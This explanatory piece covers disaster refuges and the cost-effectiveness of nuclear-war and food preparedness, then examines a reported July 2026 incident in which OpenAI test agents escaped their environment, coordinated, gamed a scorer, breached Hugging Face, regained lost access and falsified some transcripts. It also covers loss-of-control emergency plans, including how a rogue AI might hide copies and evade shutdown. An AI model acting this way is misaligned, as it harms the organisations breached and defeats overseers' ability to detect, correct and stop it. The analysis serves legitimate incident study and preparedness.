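In 2015, Nick Beckstead argued that new refuges would make little difference in most of the catastrophes people propose them for. Many disasters would leave enough survivors elsewhere with the skills and resources to recover, so Pr(E) in the formula is close to zero. Others would be so severe that the refuge would fail too, so q is close to zero. A refuge helps only in disasters of intermediate severity.

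Existing refuges narrow that range. Governments already have bunkers, navies have submarines that stay underwater for months, and some isolated peoples have little contact with the rest of the world. E requires everyone in these refuges to die as well. An estimate that counts only deaths in ordinary towns and cities would overstate how often a new bunker would save humanity, because it would include cases where a submarine crew or the people on a remote island would have survived anyway.

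Seth Baum, Denkenberger and Jacob Haqq-Misra made a more favourable case for refuges in the same year. They proposed that a refuge should be independent of the Earth's surface, including its air, so that it could survive disasters that spread across the surface. It could be underground, underwater or in space. Such a refuge would have a higher q in the cases where E is most likely, which answers part of Beckstead's argument, but it wouldn't help if the existing bunkers and submarines would survive too.

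Isolation can take a lot of equipment and electricity, as space settlements show. In Turyshev's example, a settlement of 1,000 people that grows by 1 percent a year needs about 1,800 tonnes of new and replacement equipment annually. Making more of it locally reduces deliveries but raises the settlement's electricity use from 11.8 to 19.5 megawatts. Turyshev considers settlements supported from Earth credible but concludes that nobody can yet say when a population could continue without Earth. Until then, a disaster on Earth would eventually kill the settlement by stopping its supplies, so its q would be near zero for any long-lasting E.

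Beckstead argues convincingly that Pr(E) × q is probably small. But whether a small reduction in risk is worth buying depends on how much a person values future generations. A refuge for 1,000 people is a very poor way to save lives today, but someone who cares greatly about the billions who might live later could still reasonably pay for it.

### Ranking islands

Some islands might serve as refuges without new construction. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson (2020) ranked 20 island nations, each with more than 250,000 people, as places where humanity could survive an extreme pandemic. They scored each nation in nine areas covering its location, population, resources and society. Australia came first, closely followed by New Zealand. Iceland was third, and the other countries were well behind.

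A combined score needs weights, and no past catastrophe shows how much a good harvest should count compared with distance from other countries. The top three countries were well ahead, so modest changes in the weights would probably not change which countries are in the top three, although Australia and New Zealand could easily swap places. A larger problem is that the score is not a probability, so a country with twice the score of another does not have twice the chance of survival. The ranking can help a planner decide where to prepare, but it can't give a value for q.

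The best island also depends on the disaster. In a pandemic, how quickly an island closes its borders could matter more than any factor in the ranking, and Boyd and Wilson noted that they had not fully explored this. New Zealand closed its borders in March 2020 and had very little local spread of COVID-19 for most of the next year. That is encouraging, but a far deadlier disease might spread unnoticed before the first warning.

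After a nuclear war, food and fuel would matter more. Australia does unusually well in the model by Xia and colleagues because wheat provides almost half of its calories once trade stops, and the simulated wheat there grows well in cooler weather. That result comes from a single crop model, and the only wheat simulated was spring wheat. Xia and colleagues also expect Australia and New Zealand to receive many refugees, and Australia might be a target because it is an American ally.

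Islands also change the calculation because they can serve as refuges even without preparation. If preparation raises the chance that New Zealanders survive the loss of everyone else from 50 to 60 percent, it reduces extinction risk by Pr(E) × 0.1. Crediting preparation with the full 60 percent would repeat the mistake of crediting a cyclone shelter with saving people who would have survived without it.

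### Break-even values for philanthropists

A donor who wants to reduce the damage from nuclear war faces unknown quantities at almost every step. In his guide for Founders Pledge, a nonprofit that advises entrepreneurs on charitable giving, Ruhl recommends more work on what he calls the "right of boom", the period after the first nuclear explosion, because most funders concentrate on preventing war.

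In an appendix to the guide, Ruhl first estimates cost-effectiveness directly, assuming that doubling philanthropic spending on nuclear security, which was $32.1 million in 2021, would reduce the risk of a catastrophic nuclear war by 1 percent. Ruhl warns that the whole calculation "hinges on this highly subjective input" and that nobody should take the result literally.

He then calculates the break-even reduction in risk, at which the money does as much good as cash given to the world's poorest people. A simpler version compares the spending with malaria prevention, which saves a life for $3,845 according to the guide. At that price, $32.1 million would save about 8,300 lives, so the nuclear spending has to save at least that many in expectation to match it.

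The number of deaths comes from forecasts as well. The guide assumes a world of 9 billion people, in which a catastrophe kills 10 percent and a near-extinction kills 95 percent. Forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance that a nuclear catastrophe would be a near-extinction at 5 percent, which makes the average toll about 1.28 billion deaths. The table gives the reduction in risk needed to save 8,300 lives a year at three illustrative probabilities.

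| Annual probability of a catastrophic nuclear war | Expected deaths per year | Break-even reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 12.8 million | 0.07% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.28 million | 0.65% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 128,000 | 6.5% |

Ruhl's guess of a 1 percent reduction passes the test in the first two rows but not the third, so a donor has to decide which row is closest to the truth. The guide puts the annual probability of nuclear war of any size at about 1 percent, but only some of those wars would kill a tenth of humanity.

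The same method works for emergency food. Rivers and colleagues assume that $30 million to $300 million of research and planning would make a reasonably successful expansion of resilient foods possible. To match the cost per life saved of malaria programs, spending $300 million would have to save 78,000 lives. In the model of the worst winter without trade, resilient foods feed an extra 17 percent of people, or about 1.3 billion. The preparations therefore break even if there is at least a 1 in 17,000 chance that such a winter happens and they work as well as modeled.

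Break-even values this low leave room for large errors in any single input. If the estimate of lives saved were a hundred times too high, the required probability would still be only about 1 in 170. But almost any measure meant to prevent billions of deaths will pass such a test. The American evacuation plans of the 1970s passed one even after a hundredfold cut in their claimed benefit. The test can show that emergency food deserves some money, but it is little help in choosing between protein factories, grain reserves and a treaty to keep food trade open.

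It also assumes that the measure does more good than harm. According to a Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory study quoted by Ruhl, analysts often don't know whether a proposal would raise or lower nuclear risk overall. Preparing for a nuclear winter, like civil defence, might make war more likely, and a break-even value would not reflect this.

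## The attack on Hugging Face by AI agents in July 2026

The containment of AI systems now has at least one well-recorded real case, unlike emergency food for a nuclear winter. In July 2026, AI agents that the developer OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model set up to carry out a task by itself, for example by running commands on a computer. OpenAI, Hugging Face and a team of outside investigators have all published accounts, and many of the events are timed to the minute. The accounts show how quickly people responded, but they contain much less evidence about what would have happened without a response.

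### The record

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit weaknesses in software. Some of its tasks were impossible, and many agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

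The table is based on the technical report OpenAI published in August, with additions from the METR investigation. Times are in UTC, and the last column shows time measured from when the agents first obtained confidential data from a Hugging Face server.

| Date | Event | Time from first breach |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI staff to an ExploitGym test, which they let run | 2 weeks before |
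| 5 July | After a second alert, OpenAI takes a compromised internal server offline | 5 days before |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its tests | 4 days before |
| 11 July, 04:38 | First breach of Hugging Face | – |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many of the agents suddenly stop | 21 hours |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the rest | About 2 days |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack, attacker unknown | 5 days |
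| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert warns OpenAI of unusual activity in its own systems | 8 days, 7 hours |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the tests | 8 days, 13 hours |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack | 9 days |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | 10 days |

According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, took full control of at least one production machine, collected credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), lists five datasets, apparently related to hacking tests, as the only customer content the agents reached. The company found no tampering with public models or datasets.

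Hugging Face also recovered records of about 17,600 separate actions by the agents, but that number would be a bad measure of harm. According to the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 28 percent of the actions came on 9 and 10 July, before the agents had reached Hugging Face's production systems, and only 6 percent came on 13 July, when they downloaded the source code.

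### What ended the attack

The attack weakened before anybody deliberately stopped it. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the message board stopped running at once, including all eleven that the METR analysis classed as the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably terminated them, since the agents had not been discussing a shared deadline, but could not identify it.

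The remaining agents continued until Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. It also contacted the cloud company Modal to remove them from a customer's system they were using as a base. So Hugging Face ended the attack, helped by an unexplained event, a week before OpenAI knew its agents were involved.

A simple before-and-after comparison would give Hugging Face too much credit, because the number of recorded actions had already halved, from 7,677 on 11 July to 3,892 on 12 July. As with Europe's lockdowns, the last measure can get the credit for an earlier decline. But the remaining agents still did serious damage, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* describes them rebuilding their access whenever defenders closed one path. Even after the final lockout, one agent mistook the errors for a service outage and decided to wait for it to end.

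Hugging Face's first statement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), said that the attackers had spread through its systems "over a weekend". The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend delayed its response. The company also tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender studying malicious commands from an attacker. It used a model running on its own computers instead.

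### What the lockout averted

Estimating the share of harm that the lockout averted requires knowing what would have happened if Hugging Face had done nothing on 13 July, and the records do not show this. The agents may not have done much more, because the main coordinators had gone, the others had limited budgets, and the agents weren't trying to cause damage. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and Wijk and colleagues concluded that the main motive was to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

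That motive could also have prolonged the attack. The agents wanted to trick a check that they believed the scorer would make, but OpenAI had not implemented it. If Hugging Face did not have what the agents were looking for, they could not have ended the search by finding it. But at least one important agent seemed to lose interest after others found no link between Hugging Face's systems and the test.

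The better argument for a large benefit is that later agents could have used Hugging Face's stolen credentials if the company had not revoked them. OpenAI went on running tests until 19 July, when agents using a different model found material that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's systems and used it to regain administrator access there. Revoking the credentials may therefore have averted more harm than removing the agents that were still active, although nobody can say how much.

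### What OpenAI's containment averted

OpenAI's containment averted none of the recorded harm to Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the tests on 19 July, six days after the lockout, so the time factor t in the averted share was zero. OpenAI discovered the connection only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked (Willison 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

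Containment could still protect OpenAI's own systems, other companies and anyone whom the same models might attack later, but it came too late to prevent some of the harm to OpenAI's systems. Between the alert at 12:03 and the first step to stop the tests at 17:37, agents read 956 stored secrets in those systems and took control of an underlying machine. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within another 30. If it had met those targets on 19 July, the tests would have stopped by about 13:00, more than an hour and a half before the agents read the secrets.

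These times depend on OpenAI's account. The METR investigation covered events only up to 13 July and did not examine how OpenAI responded. Its three investigators had only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They estimate that about 7 percent of the transcripts contained small falsifications by the agents under test. Analysts of AI incidents therefore face a problem that is absent from most of the other cases, such as fallout, because the agents they study can alter the evidence.

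### Stopping sooner

The records allow a comparison like the one Britain's Covid inquiry made for an earlier lockdown, with the actual harm as the baseline. The table shows what stopping the agents at different times would have averted.

| If every agent had stopped at | Harm already done to Hugging Face | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|
| 04:38 on 10 July | None from this attack | All of it |
| 16:07 on 11 July | Some credentials and private data exposed | Control of production machines, loss of source code |
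| 01:30 on 12 July | Also control of a production machine, more credentials | Loss of database credentials and source code |
| 17:37 on 19 July | All of it | None |

The first row corresponds to OpenAI's claim that the monitoring system it now uses, which reads models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. If staff had then stopped every agent and kept them stopped, the averted share would have been 100 percent.

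The alert is plausible, since the agents were explicit about what they were doing. However, OpenAI improved its methods for finding this behaviour after studying this incident, and a system can easily do better on an attack its designers have already seen. The claim also does not cover how people would have responded to the alert. OpenAI had an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach. Staff correctly traced it to agents using an internal server as a message board, but decided that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or did not act on.

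On 27 June, people able to act had the relevant facts but did not recognise how serious those facts were. The detection lag, the time from the start of an incident until someone able to act recognises it, can therefore be much longer than the time to the first alert.

Stopping the tests on that day might not have prevented the attack either. After the second alert, OpenAI took the compromised server offline, rebuilt it and blocked the known weaknesses. The new server came online at 01:16 on 6 July, and agents reached the internet through it less than 47 hours later. An earlier stop would have worked only if OpenAI had used the time to make lasting changes.

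### Pauses in training

Pausing the training or use of a model is a broader kind of containment, and the first question is whether the pause covers every model it should. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that all work using the research model's family was shut down. On 25 July, the company stopped all training and use of the model and of models derived from it. On 29 July, it found and shut down another version from the same family. The reported shutdown had therefore been incomplete for at least six days.

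OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in another training run got past network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

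Five incidents involving OpenAI that later became public began on 26 May, 18 June, 11 July, 19 July and 20 September, or about one every 29 days. At that rate, stopping all relevant work for two weeks would avert about half an incident. The August pause would have averted less, because it covered only some training and both July incidents began in tests. The estimate is rough because it relies on only five known cases, and new safeguards may have changed the rate.

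Like a lockdown, a pause can postpone harm without averting it. If OpenAI resumes the same work with the same safeguards, the incidents will resume too. The lasting benefit comes from what the company fixes during the pause. The drawback is that a pause delays research, including the tests that are supposed to reveal dangerous abilities before a model's release.

### Lags in other incidents

The delays vary widely across other incidents disclosed in 2026. The Medicare case involved the online portal of Australia's public health insurance scheme. Anthropic, another AI developer, disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. The table also includes an earlier, apparently unconnected episode in which OpenAI agents used Hugging Face accounts without permission.

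| Incident | Began | Developer aware | Disclosed | Start to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier use of Hugging Face accounts | 26 May | Staff saw related activity at about that time | 26 August, by OpenAI | 92 days |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September, to the government | 84 days |
| Main attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face | 5 days |
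| Anthropic's three breached organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July, by Anthropic | 3–4 months for the earliest |
| OpenAI training run | 20 September | By 25 September | By 25 September | 5 days or less |

The 84 days in the Medicare case include two delays. OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to learn of the incident, then between 10 and 40 days to tell the government. Better monitoring might shorten the first delay, but OpenAI could have shortened the second just by deciding to report sooner. An organisation that doesn't know it has been affected has no reason to change its passwords or look for stolen data, so harm that a prompt warning could avert may keep growing. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI contacted the company the same day it found the stolen credentials.

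The public learned of the main attack on Hugging Face quickly because Hugging Face detected it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI's disclosure came five days after Hugging Face's. If Hugging Face had noticed nothing, the earliest warning would have been OpenAI's alert on 19 July, which concerned OpenAI's own systems.

### Code that a maintainer refused

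In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, an AI agent submitted malicious code to an outside software project. The project's maintainer, who had no part in the test, refused it. This averted all of the harm the code might have done to the project's users.

The harm the maintainer averted by refusing the code depends on how many people would have installed it. As a rough guide, a malicious package that Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had published in a public software library ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency. If the refused code would have spread equally far, the maintainer protected 15 systems. But the number could be anywhere from zero to many thousands, depending on how widely the project is used.

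Maintainers may not always catch such code. If each maintainer has a 90 percent chance of refusing it and decides independently, an agent that submits code to ten projects has a 65 percent chance of getting it into at least one. A bystander's success is good evidence that human review can work, but a developer can't count on such reviews in its own containment plan unless it knows how often they fail.

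### Incidents that nobody hears about

An incident becomes public only if someone notices it, recognises AI's role and decides to disclose it. Hugging Face was unusually well placed to do all three because it is an AI company that uses AI models to detect intrusions. A small business attacked by the same intruders might not have noticed them, or might have mistaken them for ordinary criminals. Average response times may therefore be shorter for disclosed incidents than for all incidents.

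Selection can also make containment look worse than it is, because companies have little reason to publicise an incident that they stopped in minutes. Suppose that 60 of 100 incidents end within an hour and 40 last for days, and that companies disclose 5 percent of the short ones and 25 percent of the long ones. The public then hears of three short incidents and ten long ones, so long incidents make up 77 percent of known cases but only 40 percent of all incidents.

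A third bias arises because the incidents are recent, as it does in studies of diseases with long incubation periods. A list compiled in October 2026 can't include a June incident that somebody will discover next year, so it misses the longest lags and its average lag is too short. For example, the use of Hugging Face accounts in May became public in a report about a later and larger attack, and might otherwise have stayed unknown.

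Deliberate testing gives a better idea of how often agents misbehave, because the testers know how many runs they made. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a news article, reports that all five leading models examined by the UK AI Security Institute tried to cheat in its hacking tests, in 8 to 14 percent of runs. The institute called those counts a lower bound. Such rates don't transfer directly to ordinary use. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and software setup that its customers get could cut the models' tendency to break into systems outside the task to less than a hundredth of its level in testing.

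METR has called for independent investigations of serious incidents. According to The Decoder, these would examine what caused the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably address it. This would check claims such as those OpenAI has made about its new monitoring, though METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

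## Emergency plans for losing control of an AI system

Hugging Face and OpenAI stopped the agents of July 2026 by revoking credentials and ending tests. Those steps would not be enough against an AI system that had copied itself to computers its developer couldn't reach. Researchers call it loss of control when people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop a system. Several groups have published plans for such an emergency since 2024. The plans are based on analogies, engineering judgement and exercises, because nobody has had to carry one out on a large scale.

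### Gaps in detection, thresholds and containment

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined whether the US government could detect and respond to sudden threats from AI, with loss of control as one of its three scenarios. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a broader study published by the American research organisation RAND, found gaps at every stage of a response.

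Governments and developers have not agreed which abilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs matter most. To detect problems, they rely on tests before release and on monitoring by the developers, with few outside checks. A model may behave differently in a test than in use, and people can modify an open-source model and run it with little oversight.

Nobody has set a clear threshold for escalating a loss-of-control incident to an emergency. In the Hugging Face case, a rule for stopping tests might have helped OpenAI's staff. Better detection would not have, because they found the cause of the 27 June alert but let the test continue.

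Ordinary security tools such as firewalls and malware detection may fail to contain an advanced system, especially if it gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers prepare fast, flexible containment measures, write escalation rules and practise them regularly. They also want governments to consider making incident reports compulsory.

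*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) lists the deadlines some governments have set for reporting AI incidents. California requires a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The European Union's voluntary code of practice allows two days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. China has guidelines with four levels of severity and four phases of response, from prevention to recovery.

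A reporting deadline can't make a developer discover an incident sooner. In the Medicare case, reporting within five days of discovering the incident would have brought OpenAI's warning forward by 5 to 35 days, but the Australian government would still not have heard until at least 49 days after the incident began.

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposes a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5. The scale uses seven indicators, including deception, resistance to shutdown and unauthorised acquisition of resources. Level 0 is normal operation, and Level 1 covers signs that appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 4 includes widespread incidents in ordinary use, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, corrective measures no longer work and the harm is widespread.

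The July attack is hard to place on this scale. It began in a test, which suggests Level 1, but it did measurable harm to another company, which suggests Level 4. Officials who had tied a response to each level would have had to decide which level applied before acting.

### Three measures of last resort

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what the United States could do if an AI had spread around the world and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, told Vox that in discussions of such scenarios "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities". He chose three options that might work worldwide and that one country might carry out quickly by itself.

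| Measure | Intended effect | Collateral damage | What Vermeer could not determine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions in space | Disable the electronics and power supply that the AI needs | Loss of power and communications, possible nuclear retaliation | How much equipment the pulse would damage |
| Shutdown of the global internet | Stop the AI from copying itself and coordinating its copies | Severe disruption of finance, infrastructure and public safety | Whether a capable AI could find other routes |
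| Counter-AI tools | Use up the AI's computing power, or find and delete it | Probably less, unless the tool itself gets out of control | Whether a tool could defeat the AI and still obey people |

The pulse could induce about 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, enough to ruin small electronic parts. But a windowless building with metal sides cuts the field inside to a tenth. The pulse is also strong only over about 100,000 square kilometres beneath each explosion, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Data centres would be the main targets, and their construction may shield them better than most buildings, so an estimate based on average electronics could overstate the damage to the AI. Vermeer thinks the real effect probably can't be known without setting off a pulse. Other countries could also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack.

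He considers attacking the systems that direct internet traffic as well as the cables. Networks tell each other which routes to use, and if the largest providers all withdrew their routes at once, most of the internet would become unreachable, but most of these providers are probably outside the United States. The system that turns website names into numerical addresses looks like an easier target, because 12 organisations run its 13 root servers and nine of them are American. However, stored copies of the addresses would keep many websites reachable for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly, so a shutdown might do more harm to people than to the AI.

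Cutting physical connections would be more robust, but there are more than 1,000 internet exchange points and 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the busiest 10 to 20 exchange points and key groups of cables would disrupt most traffic, though satellites and private links would still carry some. None of these shutdowns would destroy the AI, and people would have to organise the search for its copies without the internet.

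One type of counter-AI tool, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would spread from computer to computer and use up processing power. Another would find and delete the AI's copies. This second tool could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to steal computing power from scattered devices. But the tool might need as much independence as the rogue AI to defeat it, which would make the tool hard to control. Vermeer considers both types more likely to work than the other measures, though still highly speculative.

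He concludes that existing tools may offer no effective answer to an AI that has already spread worldwide. He gives no percentages for the harm these measures could avert, and too little is known to estimate them. He is less pessimistic about emergencies in which responders can identify specific targets, where he expects narrower steps, such as cutting power to a group of data centres, to be a better choice.

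### Containment in classes

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers both narrow and drastic measures and sorts containment into three classes. It builds on *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), which distinguishes degrees of loss of control.

| Class | Typical measures | Damage from the measures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating a system, stopping work in one data centre | Limited |
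| 1 | Shutting down groups of data centres, parts of networks or autonomous robots | Severe economic and supply disruption |
| 2 | Emergency shutdown of power and production | Catastrophic, probably affecting billions of people |

Everything Hugging Face and OpenAI did in July 2026 belongs in Class 0. Gruetzemacher's example of a Class 0 incident is similar: an agent in a data centre spreads malicious software, its developer detects and stops it, and later tests take place in a more secure environment or not at all.

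He also distinguishes accidents from deliberate resistance. In an accident, AI systems may interact too fast for people to follow, as trading programs do in a sudden stock market crash. For these cases, he recommends circuit-breakers, which are automatic cut-offs that operators can reset quickly. If a system is actively working against people, he recommends deliberate steps of increasing severity. Each should stay in place until officials have verified that the threat is gone, because the AI may otherwise start again as soon as they restore the network.

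Gruetzemacher writes that there would ideally be a damage threshold above which the next class of containment becomes justified. He would set it at roughly the damage the containment itself would cause. If shutting down a region's networks would cost $10 billion, the shutdown would become justified once the incident had done about $10 billion of damage.

This threshold keeps officials from causing a disaster to stop a minor incident, but it counts damage already done, which no measure can avert. An incident that has cost $20 billion and is nearly over doesn't justify a $10 billion shutdown, while one that has cost $1 million may, if the damage is doubling every hour. A better threshold would depend on the damage still to come, the share of it that the measure would avert and the chance that the emergency is real.

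### When to act

These quantities give a simple rule. Let p be the probability that the emergency is real, H the baseline harm still to come, a the share that the measure prevents and C the cost of the measure, including any deaths or losses it causes. Acting is worthwhile if

p × a × H > C

so the break-even probability is C / (a × H). Suppose that a network shutdown is certain to cost 100 units and would avert 40 percent of a 1,000-unit harm. The break-even probability is 100 / 400, or 25 percent. If the emergency is less likely than that, the shutdown does more harm than good on average. C can exceed the harm averted even when the emergency is real, as it may have done in the evacuation around Fukushima.

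When several classes are available, officials should compare each one with the class below it, not with doing nothing. The next table adds invented values for Classes 0 and 2.

| Class | Cost | Share of harm averted | Break-even for a 1,000-unit harm | Break-even for a 10,000-unit harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 100 | 40% | 33% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 500 | 60% | Never worthwhile | 20% |

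The break-even probability for Class 1 rises from 25 to 33 percent because Class 0 would avert a tenth of the harm at almost no cost. Moving from Class 1 to Class 2 costs another 400 units and averts another 20 percent of the harm, which is only 200 units if the harm is 1,000. Class 2 is therefore a mistake even if the emergency is certain.

The rule treats p and a as fixed, but both change as officials investigate. Waiting helps officials rule out false alarms but shrinks the share of harm they can still avert. Suppose officials receive 100 alarms over many years, and 20 are real emergencies that each threaten 1,000 units of harm. Acting at once averts 40 percent of the harm in a real emergency. A one-day investigation rules out 60 of the 80 false alarms, but by then acting averts only 30 percent. After three days officials know which alarms are real, but acting averts only 8 percent.

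| Policy | Alarms acted on | Harm averted | Net benefit if each response costs 100 | Net benefit if each response costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 100 | 8,000 | −2,000 | 7,500 |
| Wait one day | 40 | 6,000 | 2,000 | 5,800 |
| Wait for certainty | 20 | 1,600 | −400 | 1,500 |

For the more disruptive response, a shutdown, acting at once does too much harm through false alarms. Waiting for certainty is also worse than doing nothing, since each shutdown then does 100 units of harm and averts only 80. The best policy is to act after a day, when half of the remaining alarms are false. For the less disruptive response, acting at once is best even though four alarms in five are false.

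This supports Gruetzemacher's advice to make circuit-breakers automatic at the lower classes but generally not in Class 2, where a false alarm could be catastrophic. It also reveals a problem with Class 2. He requires extremely confident verification there but acknowledges that it may not come quickly, and by the time officials have it, there may be little harm left to avert.

He leaves detection and verification for later work but argues that a response should still function when they work poorly. That is plausible for a circuit-breaker that causes little disruption. But the decision to carry out a highly disruptive shutdown depends partly on p, which has to be estimated through detection and verification.

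The cost also depends on how long containment lasts. If a shutdown costs 100 units a week and removing every copy of the AI takes three weeks, the break-even probability in the first example rises from 25 to 75 percent. Preparation can lower this probability. Gruetzemacher recommends strengthening supplies of food, medicine and power, partly so that leaders will be more willing to order a necessary shutdown. If such preparations halved the cost of the original 100-unit shutdown, the break-even probability would fall from 25 to 12.5 percent.

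### What exercises can test

RAND has used a series of exercises called "Day After AGI" to study how officials might make these decisions. Many people define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one scenario in 2025. In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 participants played senior officials advising the US president. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, and most of the others were analysts.

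In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles. The officials don't know who is responsible. A week later, they learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack, have spread around the world and are taking over factories.

The participants' advice depended mainly on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for example against Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. The United States could hardly do both at once, so participants asked for ways to identify an attacker quickly. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be infected and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

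These steps have an advantage under the decision rule because they could help even if a rogue AI isn't responsible. If officials think there is a 20 percent chance that one is, a measure that works only against a rogue AI is worth taking only if its benefits in that 20 percent of cases outweigh its drawbacks across all cases. Isolating an infected data centre could also help in the other 80 percent.

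Participants leaned towards more aggressive action, even if it was disruptive, because they were uncertain about further attacks. In the rule, this corresponds to a larger H. But they doubted that the government could shut down large numbers of connected machines, and they didn't know which ones to disconnect first. They also asked how well emergency measures would work (a) and what side effects they would have on society (C). The published plans mostly lack numbers for both.

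The exercises could not supply them. Their purpose was to find out which judgements participants tried to make and which tools and plans they wanted. The scenario was also written in advance, so the agents had spread by the second part whatever the participants recommended in the first. A facilitator's announcement that a shutdown had worked would have reflected only what the facilitator believed.

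The results are still useful evidence about delay. A group spending its first hour arguing over whether to blame China suggests that such disputes could delay a real response and so reduce t, the share of harm still to come when a response takes effect. However, a two-hour discussion can't show how many hours officials would take in a real crisis, when they would have staff, classified information and far more at stake. RAND plans further runs in which participants may be able to identify the attacker quickly. Comparing these with the first four could show whether better information changes decisions, but not whether those decisions would stop an AI.

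Finding out how well these measures work requires trying them. A company could order a surprise shutdown of one of its data centres and time it, or let a model try to get around a circuit-breaker on an isolated network. These tests would provide numbers for Class 0 and perhaps for small parts of Class 1. Nobody can rehearse Class 2 without causing much of the damage that makes it a last resort. The legal side is also unfinished. CNAS, a think tank in Washington, describes the US government's AI Action Plan as a high-level blueprint that leaves questions about authority open (CNAS, 2025).

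### A system that reads the plan

Sceptics object that a capable AI would adapt to any published plan. It could keep its activity below the level that triggers a response, or set up private communication routes before anyone shut down the internet. Gruetzemacher describes an AI that hides copies of itself on people's devices, with a program that follows the news and restarts the AI when containment ends. He attributes the shortage of work on emergency response partly to the belief that nobody could manage such an incident, a view he associates with the researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

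Vermeer's analysis supports the sceptics in the most extreme cases, since a capable system might evade each measure he considered. If adaptation cuts the share of harm averted in the original example from 40 to 10 percent, the break-even probability rises from 25 to 100 percent, so the shutdown can at best break even.

The usual reply is that many plausible incidents involve weaker systems. Gruetzemacher's examples include a "nuisance rogue", which resists shutdown but lacks the ability or access to make containment difficult, and swarms of modestly capable agents that are hard to remove mainly because there are so many. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, a forum post, suggests that even an AI that wanted to escape might be no smarter than a person. Designing a more capable successor would be risky for it, because the successor might not share its goals, so it might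 flee before building one.

The agents of July 2026 fit this reply fairly well, since they wrote openly about what they were doing. But they also restored access they had lost, so even fairly weak systems can adapt to some measures.

The reply is stronger as a claim about how many incidents a plan would help with than about how much of the total harm it would avert. Suppose nine incidents in ten involve weak systems and threaten 1,000 units of harm each, while the tenth involves a very capable system and threatens 100,000. A plan that averts 40 percent of the harm in the first nine and none in the tenth would be useful in 90 percent of incidents but avert only about 3 percent of the total harm.

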